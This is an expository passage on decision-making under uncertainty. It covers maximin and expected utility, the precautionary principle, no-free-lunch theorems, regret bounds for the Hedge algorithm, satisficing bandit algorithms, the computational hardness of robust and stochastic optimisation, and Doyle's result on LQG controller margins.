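Harsanyi held that maximin gives sensible advice only when it nearly agrees with maximising expected utility, which is the average of outcomes weighted by how much they matter to the chooser. Hubin's figures fit this view, because the low value of everything above 5 makes maximin look reasonable and also makes the average favour option R, unless circumstance 1 is very improbable. When the two methods disagree sharply, as they do about the job in Chicago, Harsanyi thought maximin was plainly wrong. He proposed that people behind the veil should assume they were equally likely to occupy each position in society, and they would then choose the principle of average utility.

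The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls against the charge that he just assumed that people are timid. The people behind the veil do not know their own attitude to risk. They make one choice, which they can never renegotiate and which fixes the conditions for all their later choices. A person need not be timid to buy health or home insurance, and even a keen gambler has reason to avoid a society that might forbid gambling. Rawls also argued that people who would risk their freedom of conscience for a chance of extra benefits do not understand what it means to have serious convictions.

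The encyclopedia entry also responds to the example in which one option pays 0 or n and the other pays 1/n or 1. It points out that taking the guaranteed 1/n is rational for a person who needs that much to stay alive. Harsanyi could agree, because with equal odds, expected utility also favours the safe option if survival matters more to the person than anything n could buy. The survival case shows that maximin can be right when the threshold is a matter of life and death, but not that it is right for a reason that an average leaves out.

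Harsanyi's position also has a weakness, because assuming equal probabilities gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If the farmer's list is "flood" and "no flood", a flood has a probability of ½. If the list is "ordinary", "dry" and "flood", it has a probability of ⅓. Hubin considered this kind of contradiction a conclusive objection to the unrestricted assumption, but not an argument for maximin.

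Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a position between the two, in which people may reasonably give worse outcomes extra weight, but not all the weight, even when they know the probabilities exactly. Buchak argues that this attitude supports Rawls's conclusions about inequality better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. It also fits Rawls's later remark that the missing probabilities were not the main point.

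### The precautionary principle

Governments face a version of the same problem when they regulate a possible danger before scientists fully understand it. The precautionary principle applies to such cases. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Statement goes further, calling for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established the causes.

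A very strict form of the principle, which forbids any action that might lead to catastrophe, can forbid every option. Someone can imagine a catastrophe that follows from building a power station and another from not building it. Stephen Gardiner addressed this problem in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by using Rawls's conditions. Policymakers should choose by the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, the cautious policy guarantees a tolerable outcome, they care little about gaining more than that, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. He added that they should consider only realistic outcomes.

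Climate policy is the standard example. Suppose cutting emissions would slow economic growth but leave people with a decent standard of living, while unchecked emissions might lead to catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions then support cutting emissions. They would not if the cuts could cause mass starvation, because cutting emissions would no longer guarantee a tolerable outcome.

Critics have questioned the restriction to realistic outcomes, since it is hard to see how anyone can tell which outcomes are realistic if nobody can estimate their probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a related puzzle raised by J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson. A climate model might give an 18% probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model may be inadequate, and it is not obvious how to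 combine that probability with the doubt about the model.

Hopster thinks that the puzzle has a solution and that the precautionary principle is useful in a limited range of cases. He prefers ordinary cost–benefit analysis where probabilities and outcomes are clear, and would use the principle where they are unclear but serious harm is a real possibility. A threat must first meet a minimum standard of evidence. After that, the more severe the threat, the less further evidence is needed to justify action. In his view, fears about the health effects of 5G telephone networks do not meet the minimum standard, however terrible the imagined harm. This requirement keeps fanciful disasters out of the uncertainty set, but it means that the principle still requires some judgement of likelihood.

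Peterson (2006) raised a different objection, that precise versions of the principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. Some defenders replied that his proofs assume people can compare all the probabilities and values involved, which they often cannot do in hard cases. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proved similar results without this assumption. One version of the principle implies that if two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, neither is ruled out. But it also seems reasonable that, other things being equal, one should choose the option that makes the worse outcome less likely.

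These two requirements can conflict. Suppose that each of two policies will cause either a thousand or a million deaths, and that both results count as catastrophic. The policies are equally certain to end in catastrophe, so the precautionary requirement rules out neither. Yet if a million deaths are more likely under one policy, that policy is clearly worse. Stewart grants that a supporter of precaution might reject the part of the requirement about equal likelihood, but he also gives an impossibility result for a version without it. Gardiner's conditions do not apply here because neither policy guarantees a tolerable outcome.

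Other critics doubt that precaution is a single decision rule. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denied that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argued that a collection of practices from navigation matches them better. Katie Steele, in *The precautionary principle*, treated the principle as advice on setting up a decision problem, which is to compare the feasible alternatives and include outcomes that science cannot yet confirm. On her view, the principle does not compete with the standard rules for choosing.

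Gardiner's conditions give no recommendation when every available policy has a realistic outcome that people could not accept. Some opponents of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet fear that it would cause a catastrophe, and unchecked warming might cause one too. If those were the only two options, even the one with the better worst case would be unacceptable. Policymakers would have to find a third option, gather evidence that rules out one of the catastrophes, or settle for a policy that stays tolerable over as wide a range of circumstances as possible.

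## Learning when the environment could be anything

A machine learning program works out a rule from examples. A guarantee for every possible environment must hold even in environments where those examples are no guide to future cases.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an example about oatmeal. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and wants to predict whether the other two are. Both could be tasty, or neither, or only the first, or only the second, and all four possibilities fit the six tastings equally well. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one possibility, right about one kind in two, and wrong about both in the last. Predicting that neither kind is tasty therefore does no better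 across the four possibilities than predicting that both are.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner is a procedure that takes correctly labelled examples and returns a prediction for every input. In terms of the four tasks, the decision is which learner to use, the circumstance is the true labelling, and the payoff is the share of predictions that are right. The error is the share that are wrong.

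Suppose there are 2m possible inputs, all equally likely to come up, and the learner receives m examples. The labels are yes or no, and any labelling of the inputs might be the true one. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, proves in a few steps that no learner can guarantee an expected error below ¼:

1. Pick the true labelling by tossing a fair coin for each input.
2. The examples cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so the next input is new to the learner with probability at least ½.
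3. The label of a new input came from its own coin toss, which has no connection with the examples. Any prediction of it is wrong with probability ½.
4. Averaged over all labellings, the expected error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
5. If the average is at least ¼, at least one labelling gives an expected error of ¼ or more.

The last step uses the fact that a worst case is never better than an average. The bad labelling contains no noise, since every input has one correct label. A learner that ignored the examples and always returned that labelling would make no mistakes on it. Harvey also shows that for some labelling the error is at least ⅛ with probability at least 1/7, so the poor average doesn't come only from rare, unlucky samples. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the standard textbook version of the theorem in a form that a computer can check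 line by line.

The figure of ¼ comes from letting the learner see up to half of the inputs, but real learners see a far smaller share. If there are k times as many inputs as examples, the same argument gives an error of at least ½(1 − 1/k), which approaches ½ as k grows. *No free lunch theorems* states the limiting result that, for any learner and any number of examples, some noiseless problem makes the expected error arbitrarily close to ½.

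The table shows how fast this happens for a learner with 10,000 distinct examples, where each input is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions.

| Questions per input | Possible inputs | Largest share seen | Lowest error anyone can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 61% | 19.5% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31% | 34.7% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 7.6% | 46.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.0% | 49.5% |

Each extra question doubles the number of inputs, and so doubles the number of examples that the learner needs to keep the same guarantee.

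Tossing a coin for every prediction guarantees an expected error of ½ in any environment. A learner can do slightly better by repeating the known label for inputs in its examples and tossing a coin for the rest. Its expected error is then half the share of inputs it hasn't seen, whatever the true labelling. No learner has a lower average error when all labellings are equally likely, so that distribution is the least favourable prior and this learner is the min-max solution. With 20 yes-or-no questions and 10,000 examples, it is right 50.5% of the time, so no learner can guarantee even 51% accuracy in every environment.

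The learners people use in practice do even worse than the coin in their worst case. One simple method gives each new input the label of the most similar example. It can be right nearly every time if similar inputs tend to have the same label, but an opponent who arranges the labels to defeat it can make it wrong nearly every time, so it ranks below the coin under the maximin rule.

### Averages over all problems

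Two other results often go by the same name. David Wolpert proved one for learning in the 1990s, and he and William Macready proved the other for search, the task of finding the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. In both results, all algorithms perform equally well on unseen inputs, on average, if every possible problem has equal weight.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with a learner who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. Every learner's average error across the eight histories is therefore ½.

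The worst-case theorem requires only that each learner has one bad environment, so one learner can still be better than another in almost every environment. Under Wolpert's uniform weighting, which counts every environment equally, no learner is better than another on average. For example, the common practice of cross-validation sets some data aside and chooses the method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst, and under this weighting it does just as well.

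The No Free Lunch result depends entirely on how problems are weighted. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems are not an argument for assuming a uniform distribution over problems, which he uses as a device for comparing algorithms. Under that distribution, a search method that beats random search on some problems must lose by a corresponding amount on the others, so anyone who prefers it must argue that the problems they will meet are of the favourable kind. He adds that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough, since a non-uniform distribution could equally favour a rival method.

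Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that anyone who assumes uniform weights must justify them. Under those weights each unseen label is a fresh coin toss, so assuming them amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, which makes all learners equal. They see no reason to accept the weights, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations. They accept a weaker statement, that any learner that works from data alone fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. This still allows some learners to be strictly better than others. They cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that, in certain prediction problems, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in others too, so no learner is best.

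Their objection is persuasive against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it does not affect the worst-case theorem. The proof of that theorem uses the uniform distribution only to show that a bad labelling exists, so the theorem does not assume that the world follows that distribution.

### Two readings of the same theorem

In their 2021 exchange, Dalrymple took the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that worst-case problems are too easy, while Steinhardt took them to mean that such problems are usually impossible. The lookup table with a coin supports both readings, because it is easy to program and optimal for the worst case, but useless.

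Dalrymple's own example was brute-force search. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes and the searcher has to open that box. Any fixed order takes 1,000 steps at worst, since the prize might be in the last box, so the worst case cannot be improved. Steinhardt points out that knowing 1,000 is optimal doesn't help a searcher who has time to open only 50 boxes. Opening the boxes in random order lowers the expected number to 500.5 wherever the prize is, but that is still about ten times as many as the searcher has time for, and by Yao's principle no method can guarantee a lower expected number.

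Dalrymple would move on to average cases, but Steinhardt thought it reasonable to treat one chosen part of the environment as worst-case and make statistical assumptions about the rest. He had tried this in one of his papers, making as few statistical assumptions as possible, and reported that the method was far too brittle in practice because those few assumptions were unreasonable.

The commenter who called low regret a reasonable goal still judged a learner by its worst case, but measured its performance relative to a stated set of predictors. A learner may be able to do nearly as well as the best of those predictors in every environment. The commenter thought this less useful, though, than solving the problems at hand and trying the same thing again tomorrow.

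### Regret over many rounds

Savage's version of regret concerns a single choice. In the learning version, a learner makes a prediction in each of T rounds, with advice from N experts, and finds out after each round who was right. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules such as "always say yes". Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the single best expert, which nobody can identify until the end.

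If regret compared the learner with the right answer in every round, it would just be the number of mistakes, and a coin toss would again be the best anyone could guarantee. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives this as the reason for comparing the learner with the experts instead.

A learner that doesn't randomise can still do badly by this measure. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and an opponent who can work out each prediction in advance makes the opposite answer correct. The learner is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two experts is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes. As with the guard and the two doors, randomising solves this only if the opponent can't see the result of the coin flip before choosing.

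The Hedge algorithm, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, randomises in proportion to each expert's record:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. When the answer is known, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), and return to step 2.

The learning rate η (eta) sets how severely the algorithm penalises a mistake. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives Freund and Schapire's choice, η = √(8 ln N / T), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2) for any expert advice and any answers.

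Hazan proves a bound of this kind by following the experts' total weight, which starts at N. If the algorithm is likely to be wrong in some round, experts with a large share of the weight must be wrong, so the total falls sharply. More exactly, if the algorithm errs with probability p, the new total is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times the old one. Let M be the algorithm's expected number of mistakes over all T rounds and L the best expert's number. The total ends at N e^(−ηM + η²T/8) or less. It can't be smaller than the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

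M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which expert is best, and it shrinks if the algorithm penalises mistakes more severely. The second is the extra loss from overreacting to bad luck, which grows as the penalties become more severe. Freund and Schapire's learning rate makes the two terms equal.

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. An expert with 50 more mistakes than another has about a twentieth of its weight. The bound is about 152 extra mistakes, or 0.015 a round. It grows slowly as experts are added because it depends only on the logarithm of their number, and with a million experts it is about 263. Regret per round falls as the game goes on, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

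A simpler proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives √(2T ln N), which is twice as large. Someone who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can lower the learning rate as the game proceeds. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, about 215 in the example, and notes that no algorithm can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly than these.

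If the answers and all 100 experts' predictions are independent coin tosses, any learner will make 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds. Each expert will also average 5,000, but the best of the hundred will make about 125 fewer by luck alone. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 125, so the guarantee of 152 is close to the best possible.

### When low regret is not good enough

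If the best of the 100 experts is wrong 45% of the time, Hedge guarantees an expected error rate of no more than 46.5%. The regret is as low as before, but this guarantee is too weak for a user who can accept an error rate of at most 10%. The bound limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert, and how good that expert is depends on the environment.

The guarantee becomes useful if some expert is wrong at most 8% of the time. Hedge is then wrong at most about 9.5% of the time in expectation, which meets the limit of 10%. Nobody has to know in advance which expert that is or assume anything about the order in which the questions arrive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods in a similar way. Many of these methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate rules chosen by the user, and are guaranteed only to perform close to the best rule in that class.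 The user is responsible for choosing a class that contains a good rule, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no procedure working from the data alone can replace that choice.

A low-regret method can also have a lower worst-case payoff than the min-max solution. Suppose the farmer uses Hedge with the three crops as the experts and rescales the payoffs. In any one year the crops' payoffs differ by at most 230, so over a century the regret is at most about 1,700, or 17 a year. In a typical century crop A is best, and the farmer can expect at least 79 a year. If every year brought a flood, planting crop C every year would be best and would pay 30 a year, but Hedge would guarantee only 13.

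The bound also covers only the total over all rounds. A farmer who plants crop A in a flood year still loses 200, and later good harvests don't help if the farm has already failed. Hazan notes that the theory has to assume a limit on the loss in any one round, because otherwise an opponent could make the first loss too large for any learner to recover from.

### Settling for a threshold

Hedge uses every expert's result after each round, but a decision-maker often sees only the result of the option they chose. A diner who tries one restaurant learns nothing about the meal at another. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each option is an arm with an unknown average reward. In the standard version that average never changes, which makes the environment much milder than one in which the answers could be anything.

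Someone who wants the best arm can never stop exploring, because an arm with a few early failures might still be better than the current favourite, however well the favourite performs. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) starts from Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins's theorem that any good policy has to try each inferior arm a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an arm's average is 0.1 below the best, a good policy will try that arm roughly 2,800 times over a million rounds and roughly 4,100 times over a billion.

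A satisficer can leave that question open. Reverdy and colleagues define an arm as satisfying if its average reward reaches a threshold, and let the decision-maker choose how confident to be that an arm is satisfying. A decision-maker who insists on certainty never stops exploring, but one who accepts, say, 95% confidence will settle after a finite time. If the first arm's average is 0.5 above the threshold, a few dozen tries will usually be enough, however good or bad the other arms are.

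However, settling on an arm permanently lets small expected losses accumulate. If there is a 1% chance that the arm's average is 0.1 below the threshold, the expected shortfall is only 0.001 a round, but over a million rounds it adds up to 1,000. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this by continuing to test the arm while using it. They measure performance by satisficing regret, the total amount by which the chosen arms' averages fall short of the threshold over all rounds. An arm above the threshold adds nothing, even if a better one exists.

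SELECT works in rounds of increasing length. In each round, it first runs an ordinary algorithm for finding the best arm and picks one of that algorithm's choices at random. It tries this arm a fixed number of times to estimate its average reasonably well. It then keeps using the arm as long as a cautious estimate, well below the observed average, is at least the threshold. If the estimate drops below the threshold, SELECT starts the next round.

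When at least one arm's average is above the threshold, the total satisficing regret of SELECT stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. For K arms, this limit is K/Δ up to constant and logarithmic factors, where Δ is the margin by which the best arm exceeds the threshold. When no arm reaches the threshold, SELECT's regret relative to the best arm has about the same bound as that of the ordinary algorithm it uses internally. A decision-maker who sets the threshold too high therefore still does reasonably well compared with the best arm, even though no arm is acceptable.

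Feng and colleagues tested this on four arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and a threshold of 0.93. Over runs of 500 to 5,000 steps, the satisficing regret of SELECT levelled off and stayed below that of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Only one arm met the threshold, so SELECT had no more acceptable options than an optimiser. It did better because it knew the threshold and could stop searching once it had enough evidence that an arm exceeded it, while an optimiser has no such figure to check against.

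In a second test the arms were all the numbers from 0 to 1, and about 42% of them met the threshold. SELECT again had less satisficing regret than the optimising algorithm. An earlier satisficing method, by Thomas Michel, Hossein Hajiabolhassan and Ronald Ortner, had not settled after 5,000 steps because it kept returning to arms just below the threshold. Its guarantee depends on a clear gap between the threshold and the best arm below it, which a continuous range of arms doesn't have.

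All but one of these thresholds apply to average rewards, so an arm that passes can still sometimes give a low reward. The exception is a second set of objectives from Reverdy and colleagues, which requires each individual reward to be high enough with a given probability. They show that, for normally distributed rewards, this is equivalent to an adjusted threshold on the average.

How much satisficing reduces regret also depends on the margin Δ. Feng and colleagues prove that for any margin and any algorithm, there is a two-armed problem on which the satisficing regret is of order 1/Δ over at least 1/Δ² rounds. If the margin can be as small as 1/√T, the regret over T rounds can therefore be of order √T, the same order as a good optimising algorithm's worst-case regret. When the margin is large, satisficing can lead to far less regret than optimising. But a guarantee for every problem with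 an acceptable arm has to cover those in which the best arm is barely acceptable, and for these the advantage largely disappears.

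## When the worst case is easier or harder to compute

Dalrymple thought that worst cases were usually easier to optimise than averages because a single circumstance determines a decision's worst case, but this reasoning applies to evaluating one decision. Finding the best decision requires comparing many, and each may have a different worst circumstance. Dalrymple himself noted that nearly every sorting method is fastest on a list that is already in order, but the slowest input depends on the method. His argument is therefore strongest when the same circumstance is worst for every decision, or when a simple formula identifies the worst one.

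Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a method that fast for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting solutions can be harder than finding one.

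### Averages that are hard to calculate

Suppose a delivery firm can carry 160 tonnes a week and pays a haulier to carry anything above that. It has 30 customers, each equally likely to order any amount between zero and their own maximum. If the maximums add up to 300 tonnes, the worst case is a week in which everyone orders the maximum and the haulier has to carry 140 tonnes. Calculating that excess takes one subtraction, and the same week would be the worst for any other capacity.

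The average excess is much harder to calculate exactly. The standard formula has a term for every subset of the customers, so 30 customers produce more than a billion terms. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *A Comment on “Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems”*, proved that the problem is #P-hard. In their proof, a small increase in capacity reduces the average excess in proportion to the probability that orders exceed capacity. Anyone who could calculate the average very precisely at two nearby capacities could work out that probability, and earlier researchers had shown that calculating that probability is #P-hard.

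Martin Dyer and Leen Stougie had published a proof of a similar result in 2006, but it contained an error. If four customers each order up to 1 tonne and the capacity is 1 tonne, the formula in the proof gives a probability of −1/120 that the orders fit, when the true probability is 1/24. Dyer and Stougie accepted the correction and gave a new proof in *Erratum to: Computational complexity of stochastic programming problems* (2015).

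Calculating the average is hard, and so is choosing the decision with the best average. Suppose an insurer offers to pay for the excess in return for a fixed premium. On average, the firm gains from the insurance exactly when the premium is lower than the expected cost of the excess. A method that always chose correctly whether to buy the insurance could therefore find the expected cost by bisection, trying one premium after another.

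These results apply only to extremely precise answers. For ten customers who each order up to 1 tonne, the theorem permits an error of about 10^−59 tonnes. Simulating about 26,500 weeks is enough to estimate the firm's average excess to within 1.4 tonnes with 99% confidence, however many customers it has. Satisficing for the average case can therefore be easy even when calculating the exact average is not. For example, if the firm can accept an average excess of up to 10 tonnes, the simulation will show whether the average is acceptable unless the true value is close to 10.

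The firm's problem is a simple case of two-stage stochastic programming, in which someone makes a decision, learns the circumstances, and then makes the best available adjustment. Simulation helps less when the circumstances also change what each adjustment achieves. Hanasusanto and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal decision in that version is NP-hard, even with a much larger permitted error.

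### Linear programs with uncertain numbers

Solving a linear program means choosing quantities that maximise one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. For example, a lorry might carry 40 crates of tins at about 10 kg each and 20 crates of jars at about 20 kg each, for a total of 800 kg. Suppose the crates of tins could all be up to 1 kg heavier than expected and the crates of jars up to 3 kg heavier. If both errors can reach their maximum together, the worst case is 800 + 40 + 60 = 900 kg.

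Both errors may be unlikely to reach their maximum at the same time. An ellipsoid, which is an ellipse when only two numbers are uncertain, leaves out these extreme combinations, so the worst case becomes 800 + √(40² + 60²), or about 872 kg. If the lorry's limit is 880 kg, the load is acceptable under the ellipse but not under the wider set.

Both sets contain infinitely many possible weights, but a single formula gives the worst total for any load. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) explain in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that this is why linear programs usually stay tractable when their limits have to hold throughout an uncertainty set. The resulting problem is another linear program if the set has flat sides, or a slightly more general type of problem that is also tractable if the set is an ellipsoid.

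In the lorry example, the worst case is no easier to compute than the average. The average weight is 800 kg, the weight of the load when every crate has its average weight. Whenever the payoff is a weighted sum of the uncertain numbers, a single circumstance is enough to compute the average too. The delivery firm's average is harder to compute because the excess is not a weighted sum. It is zero until orders reach 160 tonnes and then rises.

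A probability is also an average, of a payoff that is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and it can be just as hard to optimise. Bertsimas and colleagues considered an investor dividing money among ten assets to minimise the probability of a loss for a given expected return. They used 300 months of past returns as the distribution. A laptop took about 5.2 hours to solve eight versions of this problem exactly. The same laptop solved 600 robust versions in under ten minutes. In the robust versions, the portfolio must not lose money for any returns in an uncertainty set.

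The robust portfolios are solutions to a different problem, but for two of the three kinds of uncertainty set they did nearly as well on the original one. The exact solutions had a probability of loss that was lower by 2 or 3 percentage points at most. When the researchers changed each past return at random by up to 2%, at least one kind of robust portfolio did better than the exact solution in every comparison.

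Other tractable problems become NP-hard when the limits must hold throughout an uncertainty set. This can happen when a limit applies to a sum of squares that depends on many shared factors, such as temperature and humidity, and each factor can vary within its own range. The largest sum occurs when every factor is at either the top or bottom of its range, and 50 factors have about 10^15 such combinations. The problem becomes tractable again if the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid.

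### Two scenarios on a road network

Finding the shortest route through a network of roads is a tractable problem. It stays tractable when travel times are uncertain and the driver wants the lowest average time, because the average time for a route is the sum of the average times for its roads. The driver can treat each road's average time as its length and find the shortest route as usual.

Minimising the worst case can be NP-hard with only two scenarios. Suppose a journey has five stages, and at each stage the driver can take a northern or a southern road. Snow would delay the northern roads by 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 minutes, in that order. A flood would delay the southern roads by the same amounts. Either snow or a flood will happen, but not both, and the probability of snow is 0.6.

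| Route | Delay in snow | Delay in flood | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South at every stage | 0 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| North at stages 1, 4 and 5 | 17 | 13 | 15.4 | 17 |
| North at stages 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The driver can minimise the average delay by treating each stage separately. The southern road has the lower average delay at every stage, so the route with the lowest average is south throughout.

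The worst case depends on all the stages together. A natural approach starts with the longest delay and assigns each delay in turn to whichever scenario has the smaller total so far. This gives the route with a worst case of 17 minutes. The best route has a worst case of 15, which is the lowest possible because the delays in the two scenarios always add up to 30. It is quick to see which scenario is worse for a given route, but finding the best route is hard because changing a single road can change which scenario is worse.

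A route with a worst case of 15 exists only because the five delays can be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split like this is a well-known NP-hard problem. Anyone with an efficient method for finding the route with the best worst case could solve that problem by turning the numbers into delays. Buchheim and Kurtz (2017), in *Robust Combinatorial Optimization under Convex and Discrete Cost Uncertainty*, give a similar proof for a list of yes-or-no choices without a network. The difficulty comes from the all-or-nothing choices. If the journey were a divisible shipment, sending half by each road would immediately give an average delay of 15 minutes per item in both scenarios.

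As with the delivery firm's average, this hardness depends on precision. With 50 stages there are about 10^15 routes, but if every delay is a whole number of minutes from 0 to 60, the northern delays have at most 3,001 possible totals. A program can work out which totals are possible, stage by stage, in about 150,000 steps. Kasperski and Zieliński, in *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, report that when the number of scenarios is fixed, tractable methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best worst case. When the list of scenarios can be any length, no tractable method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best worst case, under standard assumptions.

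The route with the best average still gives some protection against a bad worst case. Suppose there are K equally weighted scenarios. A route's worst delay is at most the sum of its delays over all the scenarios. The route with the best average has the smallest such sum, so its sum is no greater than the min-max route's, which is at most K times the min-max route's worst delay. The worst delay of the best-average route is therefore at most K times the lowest possible, or twice the lowest possible when there are two scenarios.

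The problem also becomes tractable if any combination of roads can be delayed. Every route then has its worst case when all ten roads are delayed, so the driver can solve an ordinary shortest-path problem using each road's longest time. But the pessimistic assumption that makes this calculation easy also gives every route in this example a worst case of 30 minutes. A driver who can accept a delay of at most 20 minutes therefore has no acceptable route.

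Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in which any road can be delayed, but only a limited number at once. If at most two roads can be delayed, every route in the example has a worst case of 15 minutes, so the driver again has an acceptable route. With ten roads, their method solves at most 11 ordinary shortest-path problems, one more than the number of roads. A large uncertainty set with a regular shape can therefore be easier to compute with than a list of two scenarios.

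### When the payoff has many peaks

In many problems, the decision and the circumstance are both long lists of numbers that can vary continuously. Training a neural network to withstand deliberately altered inputs is one example. The payoff may have many peaks, and finding the highest is usually intractable even with only one circumstance. Researchers therefore often aim for a local optimum, where no small change to the decision noticeably improves the payoff.

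Finding an approximate local optimum is tractable for an average or any other single smooth payoff. The usual method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. If the payoff has an upper limit and each step improves it by at least a fixed amount, the process must stop.

When an opponent chooses the circumstance, there may be no quantity that improves at every step. Suppose the chooser adjusts θ to raise the payoff θ × x, while the opponent adjusts x to lower it, and both numbers lie between −1 and 1. If both are positive, the opponent lowers x until it is negative. The chooser then lowers θ until it is negative, so the opponent raises x again, and the two can keep repeating this cycle. Other methods solve this problem easily, but that leaves open whether any tractable method works for every smooth payoff.

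*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies points where neither side can gain by changing its own choice. Deciding whether such a point exists is NP-hard. If each side can make only small changes and ignores small gains, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems that are certain to have a solution. A typical example involves a huge collection of locations linked by one-way roads, with at most one road into each location and at most one out. If one location has a road out but none in, following the roads from there must lead to a dead end. A short rule determines which roads meet at a given location, but there may be 2^100 locations, so following the roads could take far too long. A tractable method for a PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class,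 including finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on this belief, that some min-max problems require exponentially more evaluations of the payoff than comparable problems without an opponent. This result applies to methods whose only information about the payoff is its value and slope at chosen points.

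Their proof applied only to problems whose constraints linked the two sides' choices, so that the opponent's options depended on what the chooser did. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that when the two sides have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs, a simple type that includes θ × x. In most applications, though, each side's constraints don't depend on the other's choice. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard in that case, even if the only constraint is that every number lies between 0 and 1.

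Earlier proofs about equilibria often made one player copy the other. This does not work directly in a min-max problem, because the players have opposite aims, so when one tries to copy, the other tries to get away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built a payoff from two problems already known to be PPAD-hard. Every local solution either satisfies all the conditions of one problem or, where it breaks a condition, gives a solution to the other.

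For problems of this kind, Dalrymple's generalisation fails even when the aim is only a local optimum. A local min-max point is also weak evidence of whether the threshold can be met, because a better decision may exist elsewhere and the opponent may be able to choose a worse circumstance further away.

### Controllers with no safety margin

Control engineers design devices that keep a system steady, such as autopilots. A common approach, LQG, assumes that random disturbances and measurement errors follow normal distributions and that the penalty for deviating from the target grows with the square of the deviation. Under these assumptions, an engineer can directly calculate the controller with the lowest average penalty.

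The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows the system's gain, which is how strongly it responds to the controller. If the controller can measure everything relevant without error, the optimal design stays stable even when the gain falls to nearly half its assumed value. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) uses a system with only two variables to show that no such margin is guaranteed when measurements are incomplete and noisy.

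Doyle's example has one setting for how much errors matter and another for the strength of the disturbances. With both set to 1, the system is stable only if the true gain is between about 0.92 and 1.06 times the assumed gain. With both set to 10,000, the range shrinks to 0.990 to 1.0001. Outside the range, the error grows without limit, so if the uncertainty set includes a gain 10% higher than assumed, the controller with the best average fails however high the threshold for worst-case error is.

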